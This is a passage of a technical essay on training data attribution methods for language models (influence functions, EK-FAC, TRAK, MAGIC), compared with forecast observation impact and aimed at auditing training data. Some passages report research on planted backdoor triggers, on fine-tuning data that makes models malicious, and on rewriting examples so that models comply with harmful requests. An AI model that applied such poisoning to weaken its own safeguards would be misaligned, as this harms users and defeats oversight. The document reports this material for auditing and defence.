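Influences can't serve as shares of credit, because the gradients cancel at the minimum and the influences add up to zero. In the toy atmosphere, the background's influence is −0.5, which brings the sum of the three influences to zero. Likewise, when a network is at an exact minimum of its training loss, the influences of all its examples on any behavior add up to zero. An auditor could use influences to estimate how a small cut in one archive would change a behavior, but not to say that the archive accounts for 20% of it.

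Forecasters already calculate influence functions, though for another purpose. The formula that Lupu and colleagues used to decide which satellite channels should get more weight is the influence function when written out, and its value for the second instrument was the same 0.5. This calculation, which helps centers adjust their weights, is therefore forecasting's exact counterpart of training data attribution, and the impact score is closely related to it.

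### Where large models differ

An assimilation cost function is usually roughly bowl-shaped, with a single minimum, partly because the background term constrains every variable. A neural network's loss can have many minima and long flat valleys. Its curvature can be zero in some directions, so that the inverse doesn't exist, or negative, so that the inverse gives a change in the wrong direction. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Wei and colleagues show that this is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the trained weights. Damping therefore works like a background term centered on those weights.

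Forecasters can base their background term on estimates of recent forecast errors, but no measurement determines λ. Liu and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer of the network. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 10⁻¹² for one of the same methods in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, which is effectively no damping. In the toy atmosphere, a λ of 1 would reduce the second instrument's influence from 0.5 to 0.375.

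Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The gradients then don't cancel, and the formula for the shift needs another term:

Δθ ≈ ε A⁻¹ [∇Lᵢ(θ) + ∇²Lᵢ(θ) Δθall]

where ∇²Lᵢ is the example's own curvature and Δθall is how far the weights would still move if training continued on all the data. Koh and Liang left this term out because it is small near a minimum, and most later researchers have done the same.

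Suppose the toy assimilation stops at 1 instead of 0.5. The usual formula predicts that removing the first instrument would raise the squared error by 0.33. But the estimate still had −0.5 to move, and including that remaining movement in the extra term gives zero, the correct answer for a completed fit. Forecasting centers have a milder version of this problem. Cioaca and colleagues point out that operational centers stop the solver after a set number of iterations, typically before it has fully converged, so the system has only partly used the observations.

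Chance also matters more in training than in data assimilation. A 4D-Var system fits all the observations in a window together, so the order in which they are stored doesn't matter. A network starts from random weights and sees its examples in shuffled batches, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates the error of an attribution into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from this randomness, which no method can trace to the data.

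To handle the randomness in training, Wei and colleagues propose continuing to train a finished model with and without an example, then averaging the difference over many random data orders. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting weights and the data order, and ask how that particular run would have ended with different data. Auditing a released model is closer to Ilyas and Engstrom's question, while deciding which data to buy for the next model is closer to Wei and colleagues' question.

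As in forecasting, the curvature matrix is too large to store. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Forecasting centers solve their equations by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, but even that is slow. In a small ocean-like test model that Cioaca and colleagues used, the runs needed for one exact product took about 20 times as long as running the model itself. For a network, an exact product also requires a pass through the training data.

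Finally, a language model's loss has no explicit prior and no error statistics. Assimilation gives less weight to less reliable instruments, but ordinary pre-training counts a wrongly predicted word in a hoax as much as one in an encyclopedia, unless the developer samples them differently. Pre-training also starts from random weights rather than an earlier estimate. Fine-tuning is more like assimilation because it starts from a useful model, although its loss often has no term that keeps the weights near that model.

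### Approximating the curvature

Most practical methods keep the influence function but simplify its curvature. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the curvature of each layer of the network separately. A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, so the gradient for each word is the product of two much shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the gradients with respect to its outputs. EK-FAC estimates one matrix from each list and combines the two to approximate the layer's curvature. It then makes another pass through the data to correct the amount of curvature in each direction.

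For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have about 34 million in total. In exchange, EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers.

TRAK instead compresses the gradients by multiplying each one by a random matrix. This might reduce hundreds of millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are to each other. The curvature matrix of the compressed gradients is small enough to invert directly. TRAK can also average its results over several trained models, which reduces the effect of chance but requires training those models. TrackStar, a related method designed for large training sets, also compresses the gradients, and it rescales them using information from the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights.

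Both approaches resemble Trémolet's shortcut for calculating observation impacts, which also relies on the curvature at the solution. The shortcut works well when the function being minimized is nearly quadratic and the solver gets close to the minimum, but neither condition is certain to hold in a large network.

### Following the path of training

Other methods follow the training run itself, which avoids the assumption that it reached a minimum. If the model used example i only at step t of a run with T steps, removing the example from that step changes the behavior by approximately

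η ∇φ(θT)ᵀ (I − ηA_{T−1}) … (I − ηA_{t+1}) ∇Lᵢ(θt)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and I is the identity matrix. Each A is the curvature for one batch, so each bracket describes how one later training step passes on a small change in the weights. The formula resembles the chain of linearized time steps in an adjoint weather model. For simplicity, it uses the same η at every step and leaves out the division by the number of examples in a batch.

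This formula also explains when the ordinary influence function is misleading. Consider a direction in which the curvature has a constant value a. A change made at one step shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηa at every later step. If the model used the example at each step of an endless run, the remaining effects would add up to 1/a, the inverse curvature. After T steps, they add up to only

[1 − (1 − ηa)ᵀ] / a

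where the raised T is the number of steps. If ηa is 0.01, a run of 100 steps reaches 63% of the full effect. If ηa is 0.0001, it reaches only 1%, so the influence function makes the example look a hundred times too important in that direction.

TracIn, the simplest of these methods, leaves out the chain of brackets, so it doesn't account for how later training amplifies or erases what the model learned from an example. It multiplies the example's gradient by the behavior's gradient at several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and adds up the results. If it did this at every training step and the steps were small, the examples' contributions would sum to the total change in the behavior during training. In this respect, TracIn is closer to observation impact than the influence function is.

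SOURCE keeps an approximate version of the chain by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each. MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly. It replays the run in reverse, carries the gradient back through every update, and records how the result depends on the weight of each example.

MAGIC is the closest equivalent of an adjoint, especially of the line-by-line adjoint that NASA first built for its assimilation system. Like an adjoint, it gives only a linear estimate.

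The method also requires the result of training to change smoothly as the weights given to training examples change, and with many standard training procedures it doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first can be enough to fix this, but the method then can't attribute anything to the examples used in those steps.

Storing every intermediate state of a long training run would take too much space, so MAGIC saves some and recomputes the rest. The original version needs very little storage but repeats more of the training. Quirke and colleagues added a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of training steps, and whose storage grows with the square root of that number. A run of 10,000 steps would then need on the order of 100 saved states.

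The optimizer also matters. Many path-based methods assume stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights directly down the gradient. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which also uses past gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mismatch as the main error from misdescribing the training procedure and derives a path-based method for AdamW. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run, much as a linear weather model's error grows with the length of the forecast.

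### Learning from many retrained models

Datamodels don't require gradients. Researchers train many models on different subsets of the data and record how each one behaves. They then fit a simple statistical model that predicts a model's behavior from the examples it was trained on. In a linear datamodel, each example gets a coefficient that estimates how much its presence changes the behavior on average.

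This method is the closest equivalent to the ensemble version of observation impact, because both estimate effects from correlations across many runs. Both are also prone to chance correlations. Forecasters address this with localization, but that isn't available here because it relies on geographical distance, which has no equivalent for training examples.

Datamodels also need their own training runs. A forecasting center already has its ensemble, but a developer has to train models on different versions of the data and would have little other use for them.

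### What the methods cost

Liu and colleagues timed several methods on the same small task of tracing 64 test passages to 512 training passages of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Each method ran on one high-end chip, and the times don't include training the model.

| Method | GPT-2, 0.12 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, compressed | 15 seconds | 50 seconds | 2 minutes |
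| EK-FAC, full gradients | 17 seconds | 7 minutes | 57 minutes |
| TrackStar | 34 seconds | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| AdamW version of path tracing, compressed | 28 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| AdamW version of path tracing, full gradients | 19 minutes | Not enough memory | Not enough memory |
| SOURCE | 14 minutes | 7.8 hours | Not enough disk space |
| MAGIC | 21 minutes | Not enough memory | Not enough memory |

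Software accounts for some of these differences. Another library's version of EK-FAC with full gradients took 76 minutes on the 1.5-billion-weight model, about ten times as long as the version in the table.

For larger sets of documents, the running time of every gradient-based method that Yu and colleagues tested grew roughly in proportion to the number of documents. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model by training a small set of added weights, then traced 200 questions to as many as 5,000 documents. With 5,000 documents, an ordinary text search took 6 seconds, while TRAK took about 3 hours on one chip, SOURCE an estimated 22, TracIn 28 and EK-FAC 39. Each of the four longer times covers more than one variant of the method, and the EK-FAC time also includes two simpler methods and separate scores for individual tokens. Most of EK-FAC's time went into scoring documents rather than estimating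 curvature.

A complete training set is far larger. In speed tests by Liu and colleagues, compressed EK-FAC processed 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second for a 110-billion-weight model on four chips. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 11 years, or about four days on 4,000 chips if the work divided perfectly. This rough extrapolation, from a test with only four queries, suggests that a large developer could afford the calculation but most outside researchers could not.

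Which method takes the least computation also depends on how many behaviors the auditor wants to trace. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each one, which Ilyas and Engstrom say takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. MAGIC took 15 minutes for a single query about a small image classifier, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their work across queries, so they would become faster overall somewhere between about 20 and 100 queries. For a leading model's pre-training, a single MAGIC query would take several times as much computation as the training run, so the method is more realistic for fine-tuning.

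Much faster methods exist, but they leave out most of the calculation. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples with influence functions and 57 seconds with a simpler method. That method measures how strongly each example activates a direction inside the network that researchers have associated with a trait, such as malice. It uses neither the curvature nor the gradients, so its score measures an example's resemblance to the trait more directly than it measures what the example taught the model.

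Lack of access can rule out a method before its computing requirements do. TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC need checkpoints or a repeatable training run, which developers of openly downloadable models often don't provide. Quirke and colleagues note that outside researchers can then use SOURCE and MAGIC only on fine-tuning they do themselves. EK-FAC and TrackStar can work from the final weights, but they still need the training data. If a developer saves compressed gradients for that data, it can trace new behaviors later without processing the whole training set again.

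## How well do training data attributions predict the effect of retraining?

MAGIC predicts the result of retraining almost perfectly when the changes to the fine-tuning data are small and random. Methods that need little enough compute to cover a whole training set do much worse, and deleting the examples they rank highest often changes a model little more than deleting random ones. There is less evidence for pre-training, because retraining anything but small models takes too much compute.

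### The linear datamodeling score

The main test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and train a model on each. For a given test question, they measure each model's loss and use the attribution method to predict that loss by adding up its estimates for the missing examples. The score measures how closely the models' ranking by predicted loss matches their ranking by actual loss.

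Suppose a training set has four examples, A, B, C and D. A method estimates that removing A would raise the loss on a test question by 0.30, removing B by 0.20 and removing C by 0.05, while removing D would lower it by 0.10. There are six ways to remove two of the four examples.

| Removed | Predicted change in loss | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
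| A and C | 0.35 | 0.30 | 2 | 4 |
| B and C | 0.25 | 0.40 | 3 | 2 |
| A and D | 0.20 | 0.35 | 4 | 3 |
| B and D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | −0.05 | 0.00 | 6 | 6 |

The score is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

score = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 6, so the score is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Researchers average the score over many test questions.

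Predictions can score highly and still be the wrong size, because the score depends only on their ranking. Removing both A and B raised the loss by almost twice the predicted amount, which could happen if they were near-copies and the model could learn the same thing from either. The ranking was still right, so this error didn't lower the score, and neither would dividing every prediction by ten.

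Random subsets also rarely leave out everything on one subject. If 50 documents state the same fact, the chance that a random half of the data omits all of them is about one in a quadrillion. Researchers therefore need a second kind of test, where they remove the top-ranked examples and retrain. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes such a test on the small language model GPT-2, with random removals as a control.

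### How random seeds limit the score

Even a perfect attribution method would score below 1, because it can't predict the differences that come from random seeds, which set the order of the data and often the starting weights. Researchers reduce the problem by training several models on each subset and averaging their results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for what remains:

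measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of models per subset, and λ is the variance caused by the seeds divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. The formula applies to ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly. The last two columns of the table show the highest attainable score, calculated from their values of λ.

| Model and training data | λ | Limit with one model per subset | Limit with five |
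|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, questions and answers (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On the image task, a low score could therefore be mostly noise. Even with 20 models per subset, the limit would be only 0.92.

Vary and colleagues show how to correct for this. If researchers train at least two models with different seeds on each subset, they can use the differences between those models to estimate how much variance comes from the seeds, then subtract it. With this correction, they could reproduce the usual five-seed score with half to a fifth as many retrained models. The test takes a lot of computing. To check their method on GPT-2 alone, Vary and colleagues fine-tuned the model 8,000 times, using 20 seeds for each of 400 subsets.

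Noise doesn't explain the modest scores on GPT-2, though. EK-FAC scored 0.46 even after Vary and colleagues averaged its estimates over ten models. The remaining noise limited the highest possible score to about 0.96, so removing it would raise EK-FAC's score only to about 0.48.

### Early doubts and newer methods

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae, Ng and colleagues offered an explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They argued that for neural networks, influence estimates come closer to the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit an example less well, while keeping its weights and other predictions near their current values. The estimates don't really measure the effect of removing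 the example and retraining.

This criticism still applies to methods that use only the final weights. The largest improvement since then has come from tracing the whole training run, as MAGIC does. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on an image classifier trained from scratch and on two fine-tuned language models, GPT-2 and the 2-billion-weight Gemma-2B. When they removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on the image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma. The best older method scored 0.25 on the classifier, and the older methods did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude.

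Part of this gap may exist because the test was about one particular run, while researchers usually use TRAK and EK-FAC to predict the average over many runs. A method could predict that average well and still fail this test.

MAGIC's score also fell as more training data was removed, as expected of a linear estimate. The test removed at most 20% of the data, so it provides little evidence of how well MAGIC would predict the effect of removing a source that makes up half of the training set.

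The other obstacle is computation, because each behavior needs its own backward run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward runs by tracing combinations of test questions and estimating the individual results from them. Its approximations outperformed the alternatives tested on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

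These experiments remove groups of examples. A single example's effect is so small that it is much harder to measure. Deng and colleagues isolated it by removing one example from one training step and repeating the rest of the run exactly. They compared the real effects of many removals with the estimates of two path-based methods. One method assumed plain gradient descent, and the other followed AdamW, the optimizer used to train the models. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

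| Model | Plain method, high rate | AdamW method, high rate | Plain method, low rate | AdamW method, low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The learning rate often mattered more than the choice of method. The estimates were also better for examples that the model saw near the end of training, which is discouraging for pre-training, where many updates follow most examples. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to predict the error without retraining. In their tests, the correlation between predicted and actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so an auditor could at least use the predictions to identify which scores not to trust.

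### Relevant text and causal effect

Many benchmarks skip retraining and check whether a method finds documents known to contain the answer. This is easier to measure, but a method can do it well without predicting the effect of retraining. If 50 documents state a fact, all of them are relevant to it, yet removing any one may not change the model's answer. A document can also affect an answer without stating it.

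Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured what share of those documents appeared in an attribution method's top N results. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns a certain value. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 90% to less than 10%, and EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

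BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, did well throughout. The invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents, which made the search unusually easy.

Each of 50 documents can reasonably score lower than a single one would, but they should still rank above documents unrelated to the fact. Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − p. A token the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes a hundredth of what it would without that factor. The words that state a fact can be the ones the model has learned best, so their signal gets lost among the document's other words.

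They replaced the usual loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks this factor. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. In one test of a method that simply multiplies the two gradients, the share of correct documents rose from 1% to 30% with only the token change, to 35% with only the new loss, and to 100% with both.

The new loss also helped in a retraining test on an existing set of factual questions. The researchers removed the top-ranked documents, retrained, and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. At the largest removal, the drop grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both changes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. These changes depart from the influence formula, yet they were better at finding data that the model needed. One likely reason is that the formula describes a slight change to one example, while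 the test removed many at once.

*DATE-LM* (2025), another benchmark, compares methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simple methods that don't attempt attribution were sometimes good enough. The results also depended on how the researchers set up the evaluation.

### Do the methods agree with each other?

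Two methods can score equally well on a benchmark and still attribute the same answer to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal activations, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words.

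Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and depended on the task, but was fairly stable across models. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods do similarly well on benchmarks because they often agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ.

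The choice of method therefore matters for an audit, because a gradient method and a text search could give a reviewer quite different lists of documents to read. Comparing the lists doesn't show which is better, and even lists that agree could both be wrong, since related methods can share the same errors. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain models without the top-ranked data, so their study can't show how accurate either method is.

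### Tests on pre-training data

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data and a second after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the construction, they knew it had done so from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

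One construction involved words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. In standard English, "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, but "I'm playing anymore" is not. The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of pairs, but in only 54%, close to chance, when trained without the relevant sentences.

The table shows the best result of the three influence methods for each property, as the share of the top ten sentences that had it.

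| Property | Share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| Words such as "anymore"; word order in "which" questions | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method. BM25 found the "himself" sentences perfectly and did as well as the best influence method on the "which" questions, but it did worse on everything else.

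Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still useful evidence. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it shows that "his" goes with "boy". For facts, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

Those single-name sentences may have mattered more than they seem. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that linked the two names, and many that mentioned just one, yet accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could apparently answer most of those questions from other evidence, so a method that ranks only explicit statements highly would miss some of what the model relied on. But the researchers used only one seed and didn't retrain without the top-ranked sentences, so they can't say how much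 each one contributed.

Berdoz and colleagues removed top-ranked passages from the training data of small models they had trained from scratch on books. Their method optimizes the model toward and away from a generated text and looks for training passages whose loss changes. Removing the 20 to 100 passages it ranked highest, at most 0.6% of the data, raised the loss on the generated text more than removing those ranked highest by BM25 or TrackStar. But they tested only four generated texts.

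For their other comparisons, Berdoz and colleagues used a test that needs less compute. They gave the finished model one more training step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. With ten passages from Wikipedia, the average change was 78% for their method, 57% for BM25, and 9% for both TrackStar and random passages. The test measures the effect of a little more exposure on a finished model, which could differ from the effect of leaving the passages out of training. It may also favor their method, which itself works by taking a few extra training steps.

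Removing whole documents can also be too crude. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Retraining without the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting text.

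The document scores didn't distinguish toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total, and penalized the model for learning them during pre-training. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten, with little harm to the model's fluency. This shows that the scores contained useful information that the document totals had obscured. Deleting the tokens might not have worked as well, though, because penalizing a token is a stronger measure.

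### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't necessarily apply to another. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three interventions on the same examples.

They studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. One example ranked as helpful paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. They selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking and retrained after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting only their answers. They did the same with random examples and kept the data order fixed.

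Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deleting or reweighting training examples, but neither intervention worked reliably. The effects were small and unstable, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the answers had large effects in the intended direction, and these were larger for influential examples than for random ones.

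The researchers repeated the experiment for refusals of dangerous requests, using OLMo2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The table shows two of their safety benchmarks, on which a higher score means a safer model. "Helpful" examples are those EK-FAC ranked as most likely to encourage refusal.

| Change to the training data | WildGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Delete helpful examples | 0.95 | 0.83 |
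| Delete random examples | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Double the weight of helpful examples | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Double the weight of random examples | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Rewrite helpful examples to refuse | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Rewrite random examples to refuse | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Rewrite helpful examples to comply | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Deleting the examples ranked as helpful to safety should have made the model less safe, but it affected the HarmBench score less than deleting random examples did. Rewriting the helpful examples to comply with harmful requests cut the score by half. Rewriting random examples would have caused about half of that drop, so that part came from the new answers and not from the choice of examples. The rest is evidence that the ranking found examples where edits have an unusually large effect. That is useful for an auditor who can edit the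 data, but it doesn't confirm that the original examples caused the behavior.

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported similar trouble with deletion in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They tried many attribution methods on OLMo's fine-tuning data, removed the examples associated with habits such as bold formatting, political lean or telling users that their feelings are valid, and retrained. Most of the habits hardly changed. The bold-formatting result is in dispute, because a reader who partly replicated that experiment found that removing the bold type from the right examples did help, according to a comment on their post. The reader also measured a different starting rate of bold answers, so the two experiments may not have used the same kinds of questions.

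Deleting examples has worked better when a narrow set of fine-tuning data introduced the behavior. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that tend to make models malicious, including bad medical advice and insecure code. They removed the examples that each attribution method ranked highest, retrained, and had another language model judge how malicious the answers were. Removing the examples chosen by their concept-based method reduced maliciousness most on every dataset, and approximations that need less compute often did about as well as influence functions.

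These results may differ because some behaviors have more support than others from sources besides the removed data. The malice in Kowal and colleagues' models came from data the researchers had just added. A model can learn to favor bold type or balanced arguments from thousands of examples, including some in its pre-training data, so deleting a few percent of the fine-tuning set still leaves many examples to learn from.

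### How large the tested models are

Researchers have tested removing chosen fine-tuning examples on models with up to about 8 billion weights. Tests with many random subsets of the data have mostly used smaller models, such as GPT-2 and Gemma-2B.

Pre-training tests use even smaller models. *GRASP* (2026), which introduces a method that accounts for interactions between training examples, calculates the linear datamodeling score for pre-training with a model of only 50 million weights. The test, rather than the method, limits the model's size, because every subset of the training data requires another training run. Sindlinger and colleagues tested models up to GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million weights, and Coalson and colleagues tested models with up to 1 billion. Researchers have computed attributions for much larger models, including one with 35 billion weights, but did not retrain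 them to check the results.

The full test is too expensive to run on a leading model. With 100 subsets and five seeds each, it would take 500 training runs, which would cost $50 billion at $100 million per run.

Auditors will therefore have to rely partly on small models, and there is little evidence on how well the results carry over to larger ones. The most encouraging evidence comes from Coalson and colleagues, who found that the tokens they chose using the 160-million-weight model also reduced toxicity in larger models. But all of these models learned from the same collection of text, so Matlin and colleagues consider it an open question whether the pattern would hold for new data. Scale may also change which examples matter. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, reflexive pronouns appeared in a much larger share of the top-ranked sentences for models trained on less text, while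 models trained on more text drew more on related constructions.

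## Which forecasting practices could a routine audit of training data adopt?

Developers could adopt most of the practices now, at least for fine-tuning. The hardest to transfer is withholding data and rerunning the system, which is needed to confirm the results of the others. Small models can replace large ones in some of these tests, but the best evidence for that only covers models with up to about a billion weights.

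### Where forecasters have it easier

At two forecasts a day, ECMWF can compare about 730 forecasts a year with weather that nobody had seen when the forecasts began. A developer can test a finished model with any number of new questions, but will learn only about that model. To learn more about how training responds to data, the developer needs another training run.

Forecasters also need their linear approximation to work for only a day or two, while a long training run has many thousands of updates. Liu and colleagues tested attribution over 16 updates, removing one passage at a time and repeating the run. The highest rank correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.63 for the 7-billion-weight OLMo-3, on which the most accurate methods ran out of memory.

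Forecasters can check the error variance they assign to each instrument against the innovations, which are the differences between the observations and the short-range forecast. Training data have no such figures, so an auditor can't check whether a web page or a synthetic conversation got a suitable weight.

Finally, ECMWF can afford denial experiments, while developers can usually afford the equivalent only for fine-tuning or small models.

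### What the current tools can do

Two open-source libraries cover most of the calculations. Bergson, developed mainly at the research group EleutherAI, can store gradients for later queries or score passages as it reads them, which needs little storage. It also has a command that checks scores against hundreds of retrained models. dattri-LLM, from the University of Illinois and Google, can record gradients during an ordinary training run without changes to the training code. It labels each record with a fingerprint computed from the passage. A developer could use it to build something like ECMWF's database of impact scores as a by-product of training.

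Liu and colleagues, who wrote dattri-LLM, measured how many 512-token sequences per second each library could score on four high-end chips.

| Library and method | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion | 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM, EK-FAC with compressed gradients | 337 | 84 | 16 | 5.6 |
| Bergson, EK-FAC | 2.9 | 0.5 | Not enough memory | Not enough memory |
| Bergson, gradient products without curvature | 69 | 40 | 14 | 4.9 |

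Part of the gap arises because Bergson's EK-FAC used full-size curvature matrices.

The methods that can handle the largest models are not the most accurate. Quirke and colleagues checked Bergson's methods against 400 retrained versions of GPT-2. MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. The researchers advise choosing the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows.

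### Fixing the behavior measure in advance

A forecasting center has to choose its error measure before it can calculate any impacts. A language model developer could likewise write down the test prompts, the grading rules and the smallest change that would matter before looking at any attributions.

An audit would often need two measures, because attribution requires a score that varies smoothly with the weights, while the behavior of interest may be yes-or-no. Luo and colleagues calculated influence on the average log-probability of suitable answers to 300 questions, then judged the retrained models by how often they declined to answer a separate set of unanswerable questions. If the two measures disagree, the attribution may be right about the score but useless for explaining the behavior.

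The choice of measure can decide whether attribution works at all. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes tests with planted backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. When the measure was the loss on the model's response, most rankings picked out the responsible training examples about as well as chance. Kowal and colleagues warn that tracing a single test prompt tends to find training examples with similar wording, and they suggest defining the trait itself beforehand.

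The main objection to a fixed list of behaviors is that some of the most interesting ones are surprises. OpenAI's models developed an excessive fondness for goblins, which nobody there would have put on a list of behaviors to audit. A developer could keep a fixed list for comparing versions and treat any behavior discovered later as exploratory until it shows up on fresh prompts. With that addition, there is little reason not to adopt this practice, since it takes almost no effort.

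The test set needs to be large. If a model shows a behavior in half of its answers, a test of 100 answers has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to half a point takes about 38,000 answers, which is still far less work than another training run.

### Reporting by source, with intervals

Totals by source would be more reliable than scores for single documents, just as totals by instrument are more reliable than scores for single observations in forecasting. The developer can also keep the computation manageable by scoring only a sample from each source. With 10,000 sequences from each of 20 sources, or 200,000 in total, compressed EK-FAC running on four chips at the speeds in the table would take about three and a half hours for a 32-billion-weight model and ten hours for a 110-billion-weight model. The actual time would depend on how many behaviors the developer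 traced at once.

An auditor can estimate a source's average effect from a sample, but the sample will usually miss rare documents. If 1,000 harmful documents are scattered among a billion, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including even one. Finding them requires searching the whole source.

Confidence intervals are harder to calculate. Resampling the scored documents shows how much the total depends on which ones were sampled. It doesn't show how much the total would change if the developer retrained the model with a different random seed, or whether the method is biased. For fine-tuning, the developer can repeat the run and the attribution with several seeds and calculate the interval from the totals, much as forecasters can use totals for each cycle. With five seeds, a 95% interval would extend about 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean, instead of 1.96. For pre-training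 there is normally only one run, so an honest developer would state that the interval covers only sampling variation.

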